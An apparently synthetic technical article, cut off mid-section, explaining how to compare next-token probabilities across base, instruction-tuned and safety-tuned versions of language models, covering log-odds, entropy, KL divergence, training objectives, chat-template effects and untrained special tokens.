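# Comparing token probabilities across base, instruction-tuned and safety-tuned versions of a language model

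## Token probabilities and the versions of a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers often release the same model in several versions. The base version is the model after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict ordinary text. The instruction-tuned version is trained further to answer requests as an assistant. A safety-tuned version is also trained to decline or redirect harmful requests. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

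The versions of a model share an architecture and, nearly always, most of a vocabulary, so a researcher can give each the same prompt and compare their token probabilities. This takes one pass through the network per prompt, whereas estimating a probability of 1% precisely by sampling would take thousands of answers. It also detects shifts too small to show in generated text. A difference in probabilities is often not enough to show that training changed what the model does, though it is usually interpreted that way. Interpreting it correctly requires knowing what the probabilities represent and how each stage of training affects them.

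### How a model produces a probability

Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or words with a space attached. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of items. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes one real number for every vocabulary item, its logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

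$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result $p_i$ is the next-token probability, which the model assigns to item $i$ as the continuation of that sequence. Changing one earlier token can change every logit. The denominator is the same for all items, so the ratio of two probabilities depends only on their own logits: $\ln(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$. A single probability depends on the logits of all items. If the logit of a third token rises while $z_i$ and $z_j$ stay fixed, $p_i$ and $p_j$ both fall, but their ratio stays the same.

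For longer text the chain rule multiplies the steps together. The probability of a response $y$ of $n$ tokens after a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

These products shrink quickly as the number of tokens grows. Multiplying a hundred token probabilities of 0.9 gives about 0.00003, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The shrinking also makes a long answer look improbable compared with a short one.

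### One question in three versions

An invented example illustrates the usual measures. A researcher asks each version a sensitive question with two options, A and B, in that version's usual format, which is plain text for the base version and a chat format for the other two. The next-token probabilities at the start of the answer are as follows.

| Next token | Base | Instruction-tuned | Safety-tuned |
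|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| "I" (opening a refusal) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| All others | 0.39 (thirteen at 0.03) | 0.08 (eight at 0.01) | 0.03 in total |

Instruction tuning nearly doubled the probability of A and safety tuning reduced it to almost zero, but the change in log-odds depends on the definition. The term can mean $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which compares one answer with everything else, or $\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$, which compares two answers. Compared with everything else, A has log-odds of −0.41 in the base version, 0.94 in the instruction-tuned version and −4.12 in the safety-tuned version. Compared with B alone, its log-odds are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39. The two tuned versions therefore differ by about five units on the first measure and are identical on the second, and both calculations are correct.

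Log-odds can also measure how far a piece of information moves a model's answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and varied the stated share of AI texts. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by exactly the change in the stated prior log-odds. The base models shifted by less, and most of the post-trained models shifted by more.

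Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. In the table, the base version has an entropy of 2.10 nats and the instruction-tuned version 0.99. The safety-tuned version's entropy depends slightly on how the remaining 0.03 of probability is divided. It is about 0.24 nats if one token has all of that probability and about 0.31 if ten tokens share it equally.

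The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is asymmetric, sometimes extremely so. Suppose that the eight minor tokens of the instruction-tuned version are among the thirteen of the base version. With the instruction-tuned version as $P$ and the base version as $Q$, the divergence is 0.33 nats. With the roles exchanged it is infinite, because five tokens that each had probability 0.03 in the base version have probability zero in the instruction-tuned version. A real softmax never reaches exactly zero, but it can come close enough that a few rare tokens dominate the divergence.

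### What each stage of training optimises

Pretraining minimises the prediction loss on a very large body of text, summed over every token:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

On average this loss equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence of the model from it, so it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The base version's 0.40 for A is therefore best read as a forecast of how a document like this one continues. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) use this point to criticize studies that test base versions for reasoning. A good textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the error, and a base version that continues a question that way has met its objective. Chan et al. found such passages in a pretraining corpus, including one on a common mistake in supply-and-demand analysis.

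Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss and changes the text. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and a chat template (fixed markers and role labels) wraps the two. Usually only the response counts:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t \in \text{response}} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Chan and colleagues describe computing the loss only on the response as the standard procedure, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) follows it. The practice isn't universal, and *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists loss on both instruction and response as the other option. The choice matters for anyone who measures probabilities on the user's words, because those probabilities change only as a side effect when the loss excludes the instruction. The meaning of a high probability in the response has also changed. Chan and colleagues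 argue that the text after the assistant marker always shows an instruction carried out successfully, so the most likely continuation there should now also be a good answer.

Preference optimisation works on pairs: for one prompt, a response $y_c$ that a judge preferred and a response $y_r$ that the judge rejected. In the older form, developers train a separate reward model $r$ on such pairs and then use reinforcement learning to maximise

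$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that copy. The ideal solution multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The log-odds between any two responses therefore shift by the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. If A and B were complete responses, a reward advantage of 0.69$\beta$ for A would raise their probability ratio from 2:1 to 4:1.

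Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation to do without the reward model. It maximises

$$\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two log-ratios enters. The preferred response can itself become less probable during DPO, provided that the rejected one falls further.

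The last stage in many recent training recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following. They also subtracted 10 from the reward for any response that failed to finish with the end-of-sequence token, which fairly directly trains the probability of that token. They kept the KL penalty. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, dropped it to allow larger changes, and report no instability as a result. Without that penalty, nothing in the objective rewards keeping probability on a second-best answer, and nothing directly limits how far the model moves from the earlier checkpoint.

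### Where the safety training sits

Developers usually mix safety data into these stages instead of making safety tuning a stage of its own, so there is seldom a separate safety-tuned checkpoint to download and compare with an otherwise identical model. In Tülu 3, safety and non-compliance prompts make up 110,983 of the 939,344 SFT prompts, about 12%, and the preference data includes others. Olmo 3 follows the same pattern with a smaller share, around 4% of the SFT prompts for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

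The closest to a clean comparison is an ablation by Lambert and colleagues, who repeated the SFT stage of their 8-billion-parameter model without the safety data. The average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed roughly the same, so the effect of the safety data was fairly separable. But the score that remained without this data means that much of what these tests reward came from elsewhere.

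Later checkpoints are not necessarily more cautious. The same safety average for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 was 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, and the SFT checkpoint also scored highest at the two larger sizes. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model instead rose from 64.8 after SFT to 68.8 in its first final release, and then to 83.6 after a longer run of reinforcement learning whose list of prompt sources has no safety category. Treating the final Tülu 3 model as "the safety-tuned version" and the SFT checkpoint as "merely instruction-tuned" would therefore reverse their order on this safety measure.

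### Base versions that have already seen assistant-like text

The base model has also become a less clean point of comparison, because many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes midtraining data as more specialised than the general corpus and often partly instruction-formatted. The model released as "base" has normally already been through this stage.

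The base version of Olmo 3 was trained on instruction data and on thinking traces, the written-out reasoning of other models. Of the 100 billion tokens in its midtraining mix, 1.1% come from the Tülu 3 SFT data, 5.0% from Flan, an older collection of instruction tasks, and about 8% from thinking traces. Since the Tülu 3 data include responses to harmful requests, the base version was probably trained on some refusals too. Ettinger and colleagues had good reason to include instruction data and thinking traces, because in a test run the mix with them scored higher than the mix without them on every group of base-model benchmarks.

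Ettinger and colleagues left out the chat markers. When they tried midtraining with these special tokens included, the model emitted them in its answers and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. With the same template written in ordinary text, it scored 46.02. They attributed the drop mainly to the answer parser, which could no longer find the answers, rather than to a loss of mathematical ability.

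Assistant-like text can enter even earlier. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes pretraining 1.8-billion-parameter models from the start on synthetic question-and-answer pairs, labeled "Instruction:" and "Answer:". All this weakens the sharp contrast that Chan and colleagues draw. The contrast still holds for the training objective, because a base version learns to predict text and no one rewards it for being right. But when some of that text consists of requests followed by good answers, learning to predict it is partly learning to answer requests. A small difference between a base version and its instruction-tuned successor may therefore only mean that some of the instruction tuning happened before the base version's release.

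### Model families that release every stage

A researcher who has only the base and final versions of a model can't tell which training stage produced a difference between them. Sometimes even the base version is unavailable. The developers of Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, had not released one when Olmo 3 came out. Researchers usually avoid these problems by using two model families from the Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and has a public checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 also has public intermediate checkpoints and data from pretraining onwards, as does its predecessor, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists similar sequences of checkpoints for models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and shorter ones for the older Tülu 2 and Zephyr.

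Checkpoints from each training stage help show when a change arises. In Laubrock's study, post-training on average made the models' answers a worse guide to whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, this change arose during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before training on preference data began.

The same label can cover different kinds of training, however. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 checkpoints from seven families, labeled base, SFT and aligned. "Aligned" means a DPO release in four of the families and a model trained with reinforcement learning in the other three. In the SmolLM2 family, the parent model listed for the SFT release has a longer context window and may not be the published base version, so the step from "base" to "SFT" could include some training that belongs to neither stage.

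In the invented example, the probability of A goes from 0.40 to 0.72 to 0.016 across the three versions. Several rounds of training separate these versions, but the figures also depend on a chat format that the base version never received and on the researcher's decision to read the answer from a single token. Even the same weights can give slightly different probabilities in different software. Ettinger and colleagues had to correct their reinforcement learning for discrepancies between the log-probabilities from the software that generated text and those from the software that trained the model. The probabilities alone therefore don't show how much of a difference comes from the weights and how much from the prompt format, the readout and noise.

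## Chat templates, layout and what makes two prompts identical

Two prompts can be identical in three senses: they can contain the same characters, reach the model as the same sequence of tokens, or give each version the kind of input it was trained on. A base version is trained to continue an unfinished document, while an instruction-tuned version is trained to fill in the assistant's answer after a user's request that is marked as such. Researchers comparing versions would like prompts that are identical in all three senses, but normally this isn't possible.

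There are three obvious ways to ask a base model and its instruction-tuned version "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Input | Same characters? | Same tokens? | Familiar to the base version? | Familiar to the instruction-tuned version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question for both | Yes | Yes, with a shared tokenizer | Yes | Mostly not |
| Chat template for both | Yes | Yes, if the software treats the markers alike | Mostly not | Yes |
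| Bare question for the base version, template for the other | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Giving both versions the bare question keeps the input constant, but post-training nearly always puts requests inside a template, so a question without one is unusual input for the instruction-tuned version. Using the template for both makes the input unusual for the base version instead, and the base version's vocabulary may even contain template markers that training never adjusted. If each version gets its usual format, both the weights and the input differ, and either could cause a difference in probability. The template would be familiar input for both versions if developers also used it before post-training, but Olmo 3's developers gave that up after their midtraining test.

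Two prompts with identical characters can also produce different tokens. Depending on a software setting, the tokenizer either converts a chat marker into a single vocabulary item or splits it into several ordinary tokens.

A base version has no single usual format. Its training data included exam papers, forum threads and encyclopedia articles, and the layout of a prompt is evidence about which kind of document it belongs to. In idealised form, the probability of an answer $a$ after a prompt $x$ is an average over kinds of document $d$:

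$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_d p(d \mid x)\, p(a \mid d, x)$$

Suppose a bare question about Australia's capital is equally likely to come from a quiz sheet or a forum thread. "Canberra" has a probability of 2% on the quiz sheet, where another question usually follows, and 50% in the forum thread, so its overall probability is 26%. If adding the word "Answer:" makes a document that supplies answers 90% likely, the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 45%, although the model's knowledge of Australia has not changed.

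### What a template adds to the question

The template for the Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba, is typical. From one question it builds this sequence:

1. A marker that opens a turn, the word "system", a line break, a system prompt (standing instructions for the assistant) and a marker that closes the turn.
2. The opening marker, the word "user", a line break, the question and the closing marker.
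3. The opening marker, the word "assistant" and a line break, with nothing after them.

The opening and closing markers are special tokens, which ordinary text doesn't contain. The role names are ordinary words.

Researchers often leave out the system prompt, but the template may then add one without their knowledge. The template for Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models adds a line that names the model and its developer and calls it a helpful assistant. Some other templates insert the current date, so the same script can send different tokens on different days.

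Without the closing marker after the question, the user's message could still be unfinished, and the model may simply extend it. The researcher reads the probabilities at the start of the empty assistant turn, where the instruction-tuned version predicts the first token of an answer. If the researcher leaves out the empty turn, the sequence stops at the end of the user's turn, and nearly all the probability goes to the tokens that lead into the next turn. "Canberra" would then get almost no probability, even in a model that answers the question correctly every time. Templates for reasoning models often also open a section for written-out thinking, so the next token begins the reasoning instead of the answer.

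Not every template uses special tokens. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested base models with two templates commonly used for reinforcement learning. The Qwen-Math template has the structure described above, with a system prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a fixed form. DeepSeek's R1 template is ordinary prose. It describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks before answering. It labels the two speakers and ends with a tag that opens the thinking section.

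Many tokenizers also add a start-of-text token at the start of the input. If the template already includes one and the software adds another, the model receives two. Printing the final list of token IDs for each version is an easy way to catch such errors, which a printout of the text alone can miss.

### How far a template can move the result

Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks, always taking the most probable token at each step. They varied only how they presented the question. The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

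| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The reported improvement of about 60% from using no template compares the bare question with the four worked examples. Compared with the Qwen-Math template, the improvement is 37% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one. These figures are based on the accuracy of generated answers, not on token probabilities, but the models generate answers from those probabilities, so they must have shifted a great deal. The same weights that score zero under the R1 template solve 69% of MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks, without a template, so the zero clearly does not measure mathematical ability.

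The direction of the effect depends on the model family. Liu and colleagues also gave 500 mathematics questions to base models from three families and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or only continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with the R1 template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of all without one. Instruction-tuned versions usually lose accuracy when the template is missing.

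Liu and colleagues suspect that base versions of Qwen2.5-Math do best with a bare question because their pretraining data contained questions joined directly to their answers, which would make them resemble instruction-tuned models when no template is present. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues found evidence for another explanation, that the model had memorised benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's rates fell to 0% and 2%. It had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems before, and a bare problem is closer to the memorised text than a problem inside a template.

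Memorisation is probably only part of the explanation. In the same truncation test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed only 0.4% of the problems in Minerva Math, another of the five benchmarks. Yet it scored 21.3% on Minerva Math without a template and 9.9% with the Qwen-Math template. Familiarity with the general question-then-answer format seems to help too, as Liu and colleagues proposed.

The choice of template can also make training look more effective than it was. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose, but only to near the level that the base version had already reached without a template. They conclude that the apparent gains "largely reflect adaptation to the template format". When they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, correct rewards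 took it beyond the base version's limit, while random rewards produced no reliable improvement. So reinforcement learning did change what the model could do, but comparing the trained model with the templated base version on MATH-500 could not separate that change from adaptation to the format.

A 2025 review of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning found that most had reported accuracies for the starting model well below those from official releases or standardised tests. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, one paper used a starting score of 49%, while several others had measured about 64%. Causes of the low starting scores included prompt formats, sampling settings and the way software extracted the answers. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly measured starting model. This doesn't prove that the training had no effect, because better conditions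 might have raised the trained models' scores too. Those models could not be rerun to check, as their weights were not public.

Format repair can look like improved reasoning even when nobody changes the weights. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues re-examined a method in which a small network called a router chooses which layers of a language model to skip or repeat for each question. Under the original conditions, the router's gain came only from repairing the format of the answers. When the prompt already ensured the right format, the router's first choice on every model was to run the layers in the ordinary way. Its top five choices together still solved additional questions, so format didn't explain every benefit.

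### Comparisons that keep the format constant

If chat templates distort comparisons, the natural remedy is to remove them, and the direct evidence weakly favours doing so. In *LLM DNA* (2025), Wu, Zhao and colleagues collected the responses of 305 models to 600 prompts, converted each model's responses into a short vector, and trained a classifier to recognise from two vectors whether one model descends from the other. Prompting the instruction-tuned models without their templates raised the classifier's accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the software used to encode the responses. They recommend using the same template-free format for all models because it makes the comparison fairer.

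However, the standard deviation across repeated runs was about 5 points, and the test sets held only about 33 pairs of models, so the average gain was less than one additional pair. A format that hides some of the effects of instruction tuning would also make parent and child models look more alike, which helps in recognising related models but is a drawback when studying those effects.

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, worked with probabilities directly. He used 5,120 prompts from RewardBench, a public dataset that pairs a preferred response to each prompt with a rejected one, and computed the average log-probability per token of both responses. The margin is the difference between the two averages, and a positive margin means that the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Li put a plain prompt and the Qwen chat template to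 base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 in four sizes. The mean margins were:

| Size | Base, plain | Instruction-tuned, plain | Base, template | Instruction-tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1.5B | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 3B | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 7B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The instruction-tuned version has the larger margin in every row and both formats, but the size of the difference depends on the format. For the two larger models, the gap between the versions is about three times as large with the template as with the plain prompt. Nearly all of this increase comes from the instruction-tuned versions, since the template raised the base versions' margins by only 0.01 to 0.03.

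At 7B, prompt format made less difference to how often each model ranked the preferred response higher. Instruction tuning raised that rate by 4.4 percentage points with the plain prompt and 4.6 with the template. At 3B, the increase was 3.0 points with the plain prompt and 8.3 with the template. Li tested only one model family, gives no confidence intervals for the template figures, and warns that a few very improbable responses can dominate a mean margin. Still, a study that reported only the plain prompt would have found a much smaller effect of instruction tuning on these margins than one that reported only the template.

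### Wording, worked examples and Markdown

Even without a template, a researcher has to choose words, labels, spacing and examples. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) tested formatting choices that don't change a prompt's meaning, such as capital letters or the spaces between fields. Models were still sensitive to these choices at larger sizes, with more examples in the prompt and after instruction tuning. A format's performance in one model correlated only weakly with its performance in another, so a single arbitrary format can favor one model over another even when both receive the same text. The paper recommends reporting a range of results over plausible formats.

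Scores still depend on the template in few-shot prompting, which places worked examples before the question. *Mind Your Format* (2024) tested 19 base models with zero, two or four examples. The standard deviation of scores across templates reached 35% of the mean, even for the largest models. No single label or separator consistently lowered scores. Parts that did badly separately sometimes made a very good template together, so a researcher can't find the best template by choosing the best version of each part.

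Both results are about older models, and newer ones are steadier in at least one respect. *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, pairs each problem with a rewrite in natural language and checks that the two are equivalent. Its stricter score requires a model to solve both forms. This score was clearly lower than ordinary accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and a Gemini 3 Flash preview, but only 0.76% lower for GPT-5.5. Random errors alone would cause some drop. A model that solved 90% of the problems in each form, with independent errors, would solve both forms of only 81% of them.

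The stability of GPT-5.5's answers doesn't show that its probabilities are equally stable. Rewording could lower the probability of a correct answer from 0.99 to 0.60 and leave it the most likely one. Accuracy would then stay the same despite a very large fall in log-odds, from 4.60 to 0.41.

Some variants also change what the next token represents. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five prompts. The first gives a standard instruction, the second puts the instruction before the question, the third adds three worked examples, the fourth omits the instruction and ends with "The answer is:", and the fifth asks for step-by-step reasoning with the answer letter on the last line. The next token should normally be part of an answer after the first four prompts, but the start of an explanation after the fifth. The requested layout can therefore sharply lower the probability of the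 letter B at that position without changing the model's eventual answer.

Markdown, a set of plain-text marks for headings, lists and bold type, causes a related difficulty. Instruction-tuned versions often use it without being asked, while a base version tends to continue the style of its prompt. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues tracked the style of responses through the training stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. To get the base versions to answer requests at all, they gave them three demonstrations. Because demonstrations also set an example of layout, they ran the base versions twice, once with demonstrations that lacked formatting markers (the "pure" condition) and once with demonstrations that contained them (the "form" condition).

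Neither condition is neutral. Supervised fine-tuning could appear to introduce headings and lists if a researcher used only the "pure" demonstrations, or to change little if they used only the "form" demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat the base version as a reference point and not as a directly comparable stage. They draw their conclusions about training from the later checkpoints, which all received requests in the same way. This limit is sensible, but it gives up the comparison that many researchers care about most.

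### When one version is more sensitive than the other

A common format would do less harm if a change of wording moved both versions by the same amount. The difference between them would then stay constant. The older Llama 2 models are a counterexample. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), Cox, Xu and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and sampled answers to several paraphrases of each question. They then split the variation in the answers into a part between paraphrases and a part within each paraphrase, and computed the share that lies between them:

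$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{between}}}{U_{\text{between}} + U_{\text{within}}}$$

With two paraphrases and six answers to each, chance would produce a share of about 16.7%. The share was 34.0% for the base version and 38.0% for the chat version on TriviaQA, and 25.5% and 32.1% on Natural Questions. Wording affected both versions, the chat version somewhat more. Spreading twelve samples over six paraphrases rather than one also made the chat version's uncertainty predict its errors better, but made almost no difference for the base version.

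Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made the model overfit to particular wordings. But $\rho$ is the between-paraphrase share of the total variance, so it could also have risen because tuning made the answers to each paraphrase less varied. That would lower $U_{\text{within}}$ and raise $\rho$ even if answers differed no more between paraphrases than before. For example, with a between-paraphrase variance of 1, halving the within-paraphrase variance from 3 to 1.5 raises the share from 25% to 40%. Under either explanation, the average over paraphrases is a better basis for comparing these two versions than any single wording.

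Some arithmetic shows how unreliable one format can be. Let $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviations of an answer's log-odds across formats in the base and tuned versions, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two versions over those formats. The difference between the versions then varies from format to format with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_t^2 - 2r\sigma_b\sigma_t}$$

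If $\sigma_b = 0.4$, $\sigma_t = 0.8$ and the correlation is weak, at $r = 0.2$, the standard deviation of the difference between the models is 0.82. If tuning raised the log-odds by 0.5 on average and the variation followed a normal distribution, about 27% of single formats would show a decrease. Averaging over eight independently chosen formats reduces the standard deviation to 0.29 and the risk of the wrong sign to about 4%. These inputs are invented, but the 2023 formatting study did find a weak correlation between models.

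### One common format or each version's own

Researchers generally follow one of two policies. The first gives every version the same tokens, as in Li's main experiment. This is the right policy for someone who wants to know whether training changed how the model treats a fixed piece of text, and it rules out the input as an explanation for the difference. If the shared format is plain text, the comparison doesn't show how the instruction-tuned version behaves in normal use. If the shared format is the chat template, the comparison shows how the base version continues an unfamiliar document, which can matter for studies of refusal but is a poor measure of what the base version has learned.

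The other policy is to give each version the format that suits it. This compares whole systems, the assistant that people use and the base version, each with a prompt that works for it. Liu and colleagues did something similar among base models when they measured how often each one found a correct answer in eight attempts. They chose each model's template by how often it led the model to answer at all, not by how often the answers were right.

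Choosing the format with the best score favours whichever version is more sensitive to format. Suppose two versions have the same average accuracy over many formats, with standard deviations of 2 and 5 percentage points. If a researcher tries ten formats and keeps the best one for each version, the expected scores are about 3.1 and 7.7 points above the average, so the more sensitive version appears 4.6 points better. Choosing the format on one set of questions and measuring on another avoids counting lucky results as ability, but a version whose accuracy really does vary more between formats will keep some advantage. For opinions and other questions without a correct answer, no score can identify the best format, and the developer's documented template is the most defensible option for the tuned version.

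In Li's largest models, the gap between the instruction-tuned and base versions' margins depends heavily on the formatting policy. The instruction-tuned version's margin is 0.15 larger when both versions receive the same plain prompt, 0.47 larger when both receive the same template, and 0.49 larger when each receives its own format. A crossed design, which runs every version in every format, produces all three figures. It also shows that about 0.34 of the 0.49 appears only when the instruction-tuned version receives its template.

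## Special tokens, spellings and spaces in the vocabulary

A crossed design gives every version the same formats, but a version may not have learned every token in them. Two versions with the same tokenizer convert a chat marker into the same token ID, even if that ID never occurred in the base version's training data. Some tokens exist only in the tuned version, and the two versions may use different tokens to mark the end of text. Ordinary answers also complicate the comparison, because different tokens can represent the same answer.

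### Markers that the base version never learned

Each vocabulary item has an input vector and an output vector, though some models use the same vector for both. The network looks up the input vector when the token occurs in the prompt. It multiplies the output vector $w_i$ by its final internal state $h$ to get the token's logit, $z_i = w_i \cdot h$.

If a token never occurs in the training data, its input vector stays at its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay (a small, steady reduction of the weights). The output vector changes anyway. The derivative of the prediction loss with respect to a logit is

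$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others. For a token that is never correct, the derivative is always positive, so each training step pushes its logit down. As Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain, the output vectors of untrained tokens therefore end up pointing in a similar direction, and the model can reliably give these tokens very negative logits.

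The 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 has untrained chat markers. In *Llama-3-8B-fixed-special-embedding*, the Hugging Face user imone reports weights of zero for three of them: the two that enclose a role name and the one that ends a turn. Han (2024), in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, lists the same three as untrained, along with about 250 reserved tokens, and warns that fine-tuning the base version with the instruction-tuned version's template can produce invalid gradients.

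Measuring probabilities requires no gradients, so a researcher who uses that template on the base version gets no such warning. But the three markers have the same input vector, so the base version can tell them apart only by their position and the surrounding text. Llama's attention layers have no bias terms, so at a marker with a zero input vector, the first layer averages everything before it equally instead of selecting what is relevant. The description of *Meta Llama 3 8B InitializedEmbeds*, a modified release of the base version, predicts "less glossolalia" (babble) after these markers once they have better vectors, but gives no measurements.

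A chat template supplied with a base version is not evidence that the model learned it. *DUET* (2026) reproduces the template that ships with two Qwen3 base checkpoints, and standard software applies it without an error. But Qwen's documentation page *核心概念* ("Core Concepts") states that base models "do not know the predefined chat template".

There are two common repairs for Llama 3. The modified release copies the marker vectors from the instruction-tuned version, while imone replaced the input and output vectors of the three markers with the average over the first 128,000 vocabulary items. With an averaged output vector, a marker's logit is the mean of those items' logits. The exponential of a mean is never larger than the mean of the exponentials, so

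$$p_{\text{marker}} \le \frac{1}{128{,}000} \approx 0.000008$$

The base version will therefore still almost never produce the marker, and the three markers still share one vector. Copying the tuned version's vectors into the base version makes the markers distinct, but the base version's other layers never learned to use those vectors. Both repairs are useful for fine-tuning, but for comparing the released versions it is usually better to leave the base version unchanged and give it a plain-text format.

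### Markers that developers add or train later

Whether a base version has learned the meaning of its chat markers depends on when the developers began training them and which checkpoint they call "base". Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models whose chat markers had random input vectors at the start of pretraining. These vectors did not change until midtraining, which Poolside counts as post-training, so the final base checkpoints contain markers with no learned meaning. In the larger model, the mismatch between these vectors and those of ordinary tokens destabilised midtraining. To fix this, Poolside set each marker's vector to the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell it, then trained the new vectors for 100 steps with most of the network frozen.

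Olmo 3's developers could have trained the markers before releasing the base version, but decided against it after a midtraining trial. Besides the collapse in mathematics scores, the score on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code, fell from 32.89 to 18.91 with the special tokens, compared with 29.65 when the same template was written in ordinary text. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the difference to special tokens that were absent from pretraining. A base version with trained markers can evidently have the opposite fault to Llama 3's and produce markers where they aren't wanted.

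A tuned version may also have tokens that the base version lacks. Mistral 7B's vocabulary has 32,000 items, with IDs from 0 to 31,999. According to hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, the tuned version Mistral-7B-OpenOrca gives its opening marker the ID 32001. The base version has no vector for that ID, so it has no probability to compare.

The number of logits can differ even when the vocabularies are the same. The Hugging Face user yinanxu asked why an older Qwen model had 151,936 embedding rows but only 151,851 tokens, and a maintainer replied that the other 85 rows were unused padding to speed up computation. In *Why 72B model has different vocab size comparing with other models?*, Mikasaka noted that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had 152,064 rows, while smaller ones had 151,936. The vocabularies were the same, and the maintainer explained that the additional rows were padding for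 training across many devices. A program that compares such models should remove the padding rows from both and reapply the softmax.

### Different ways to stop

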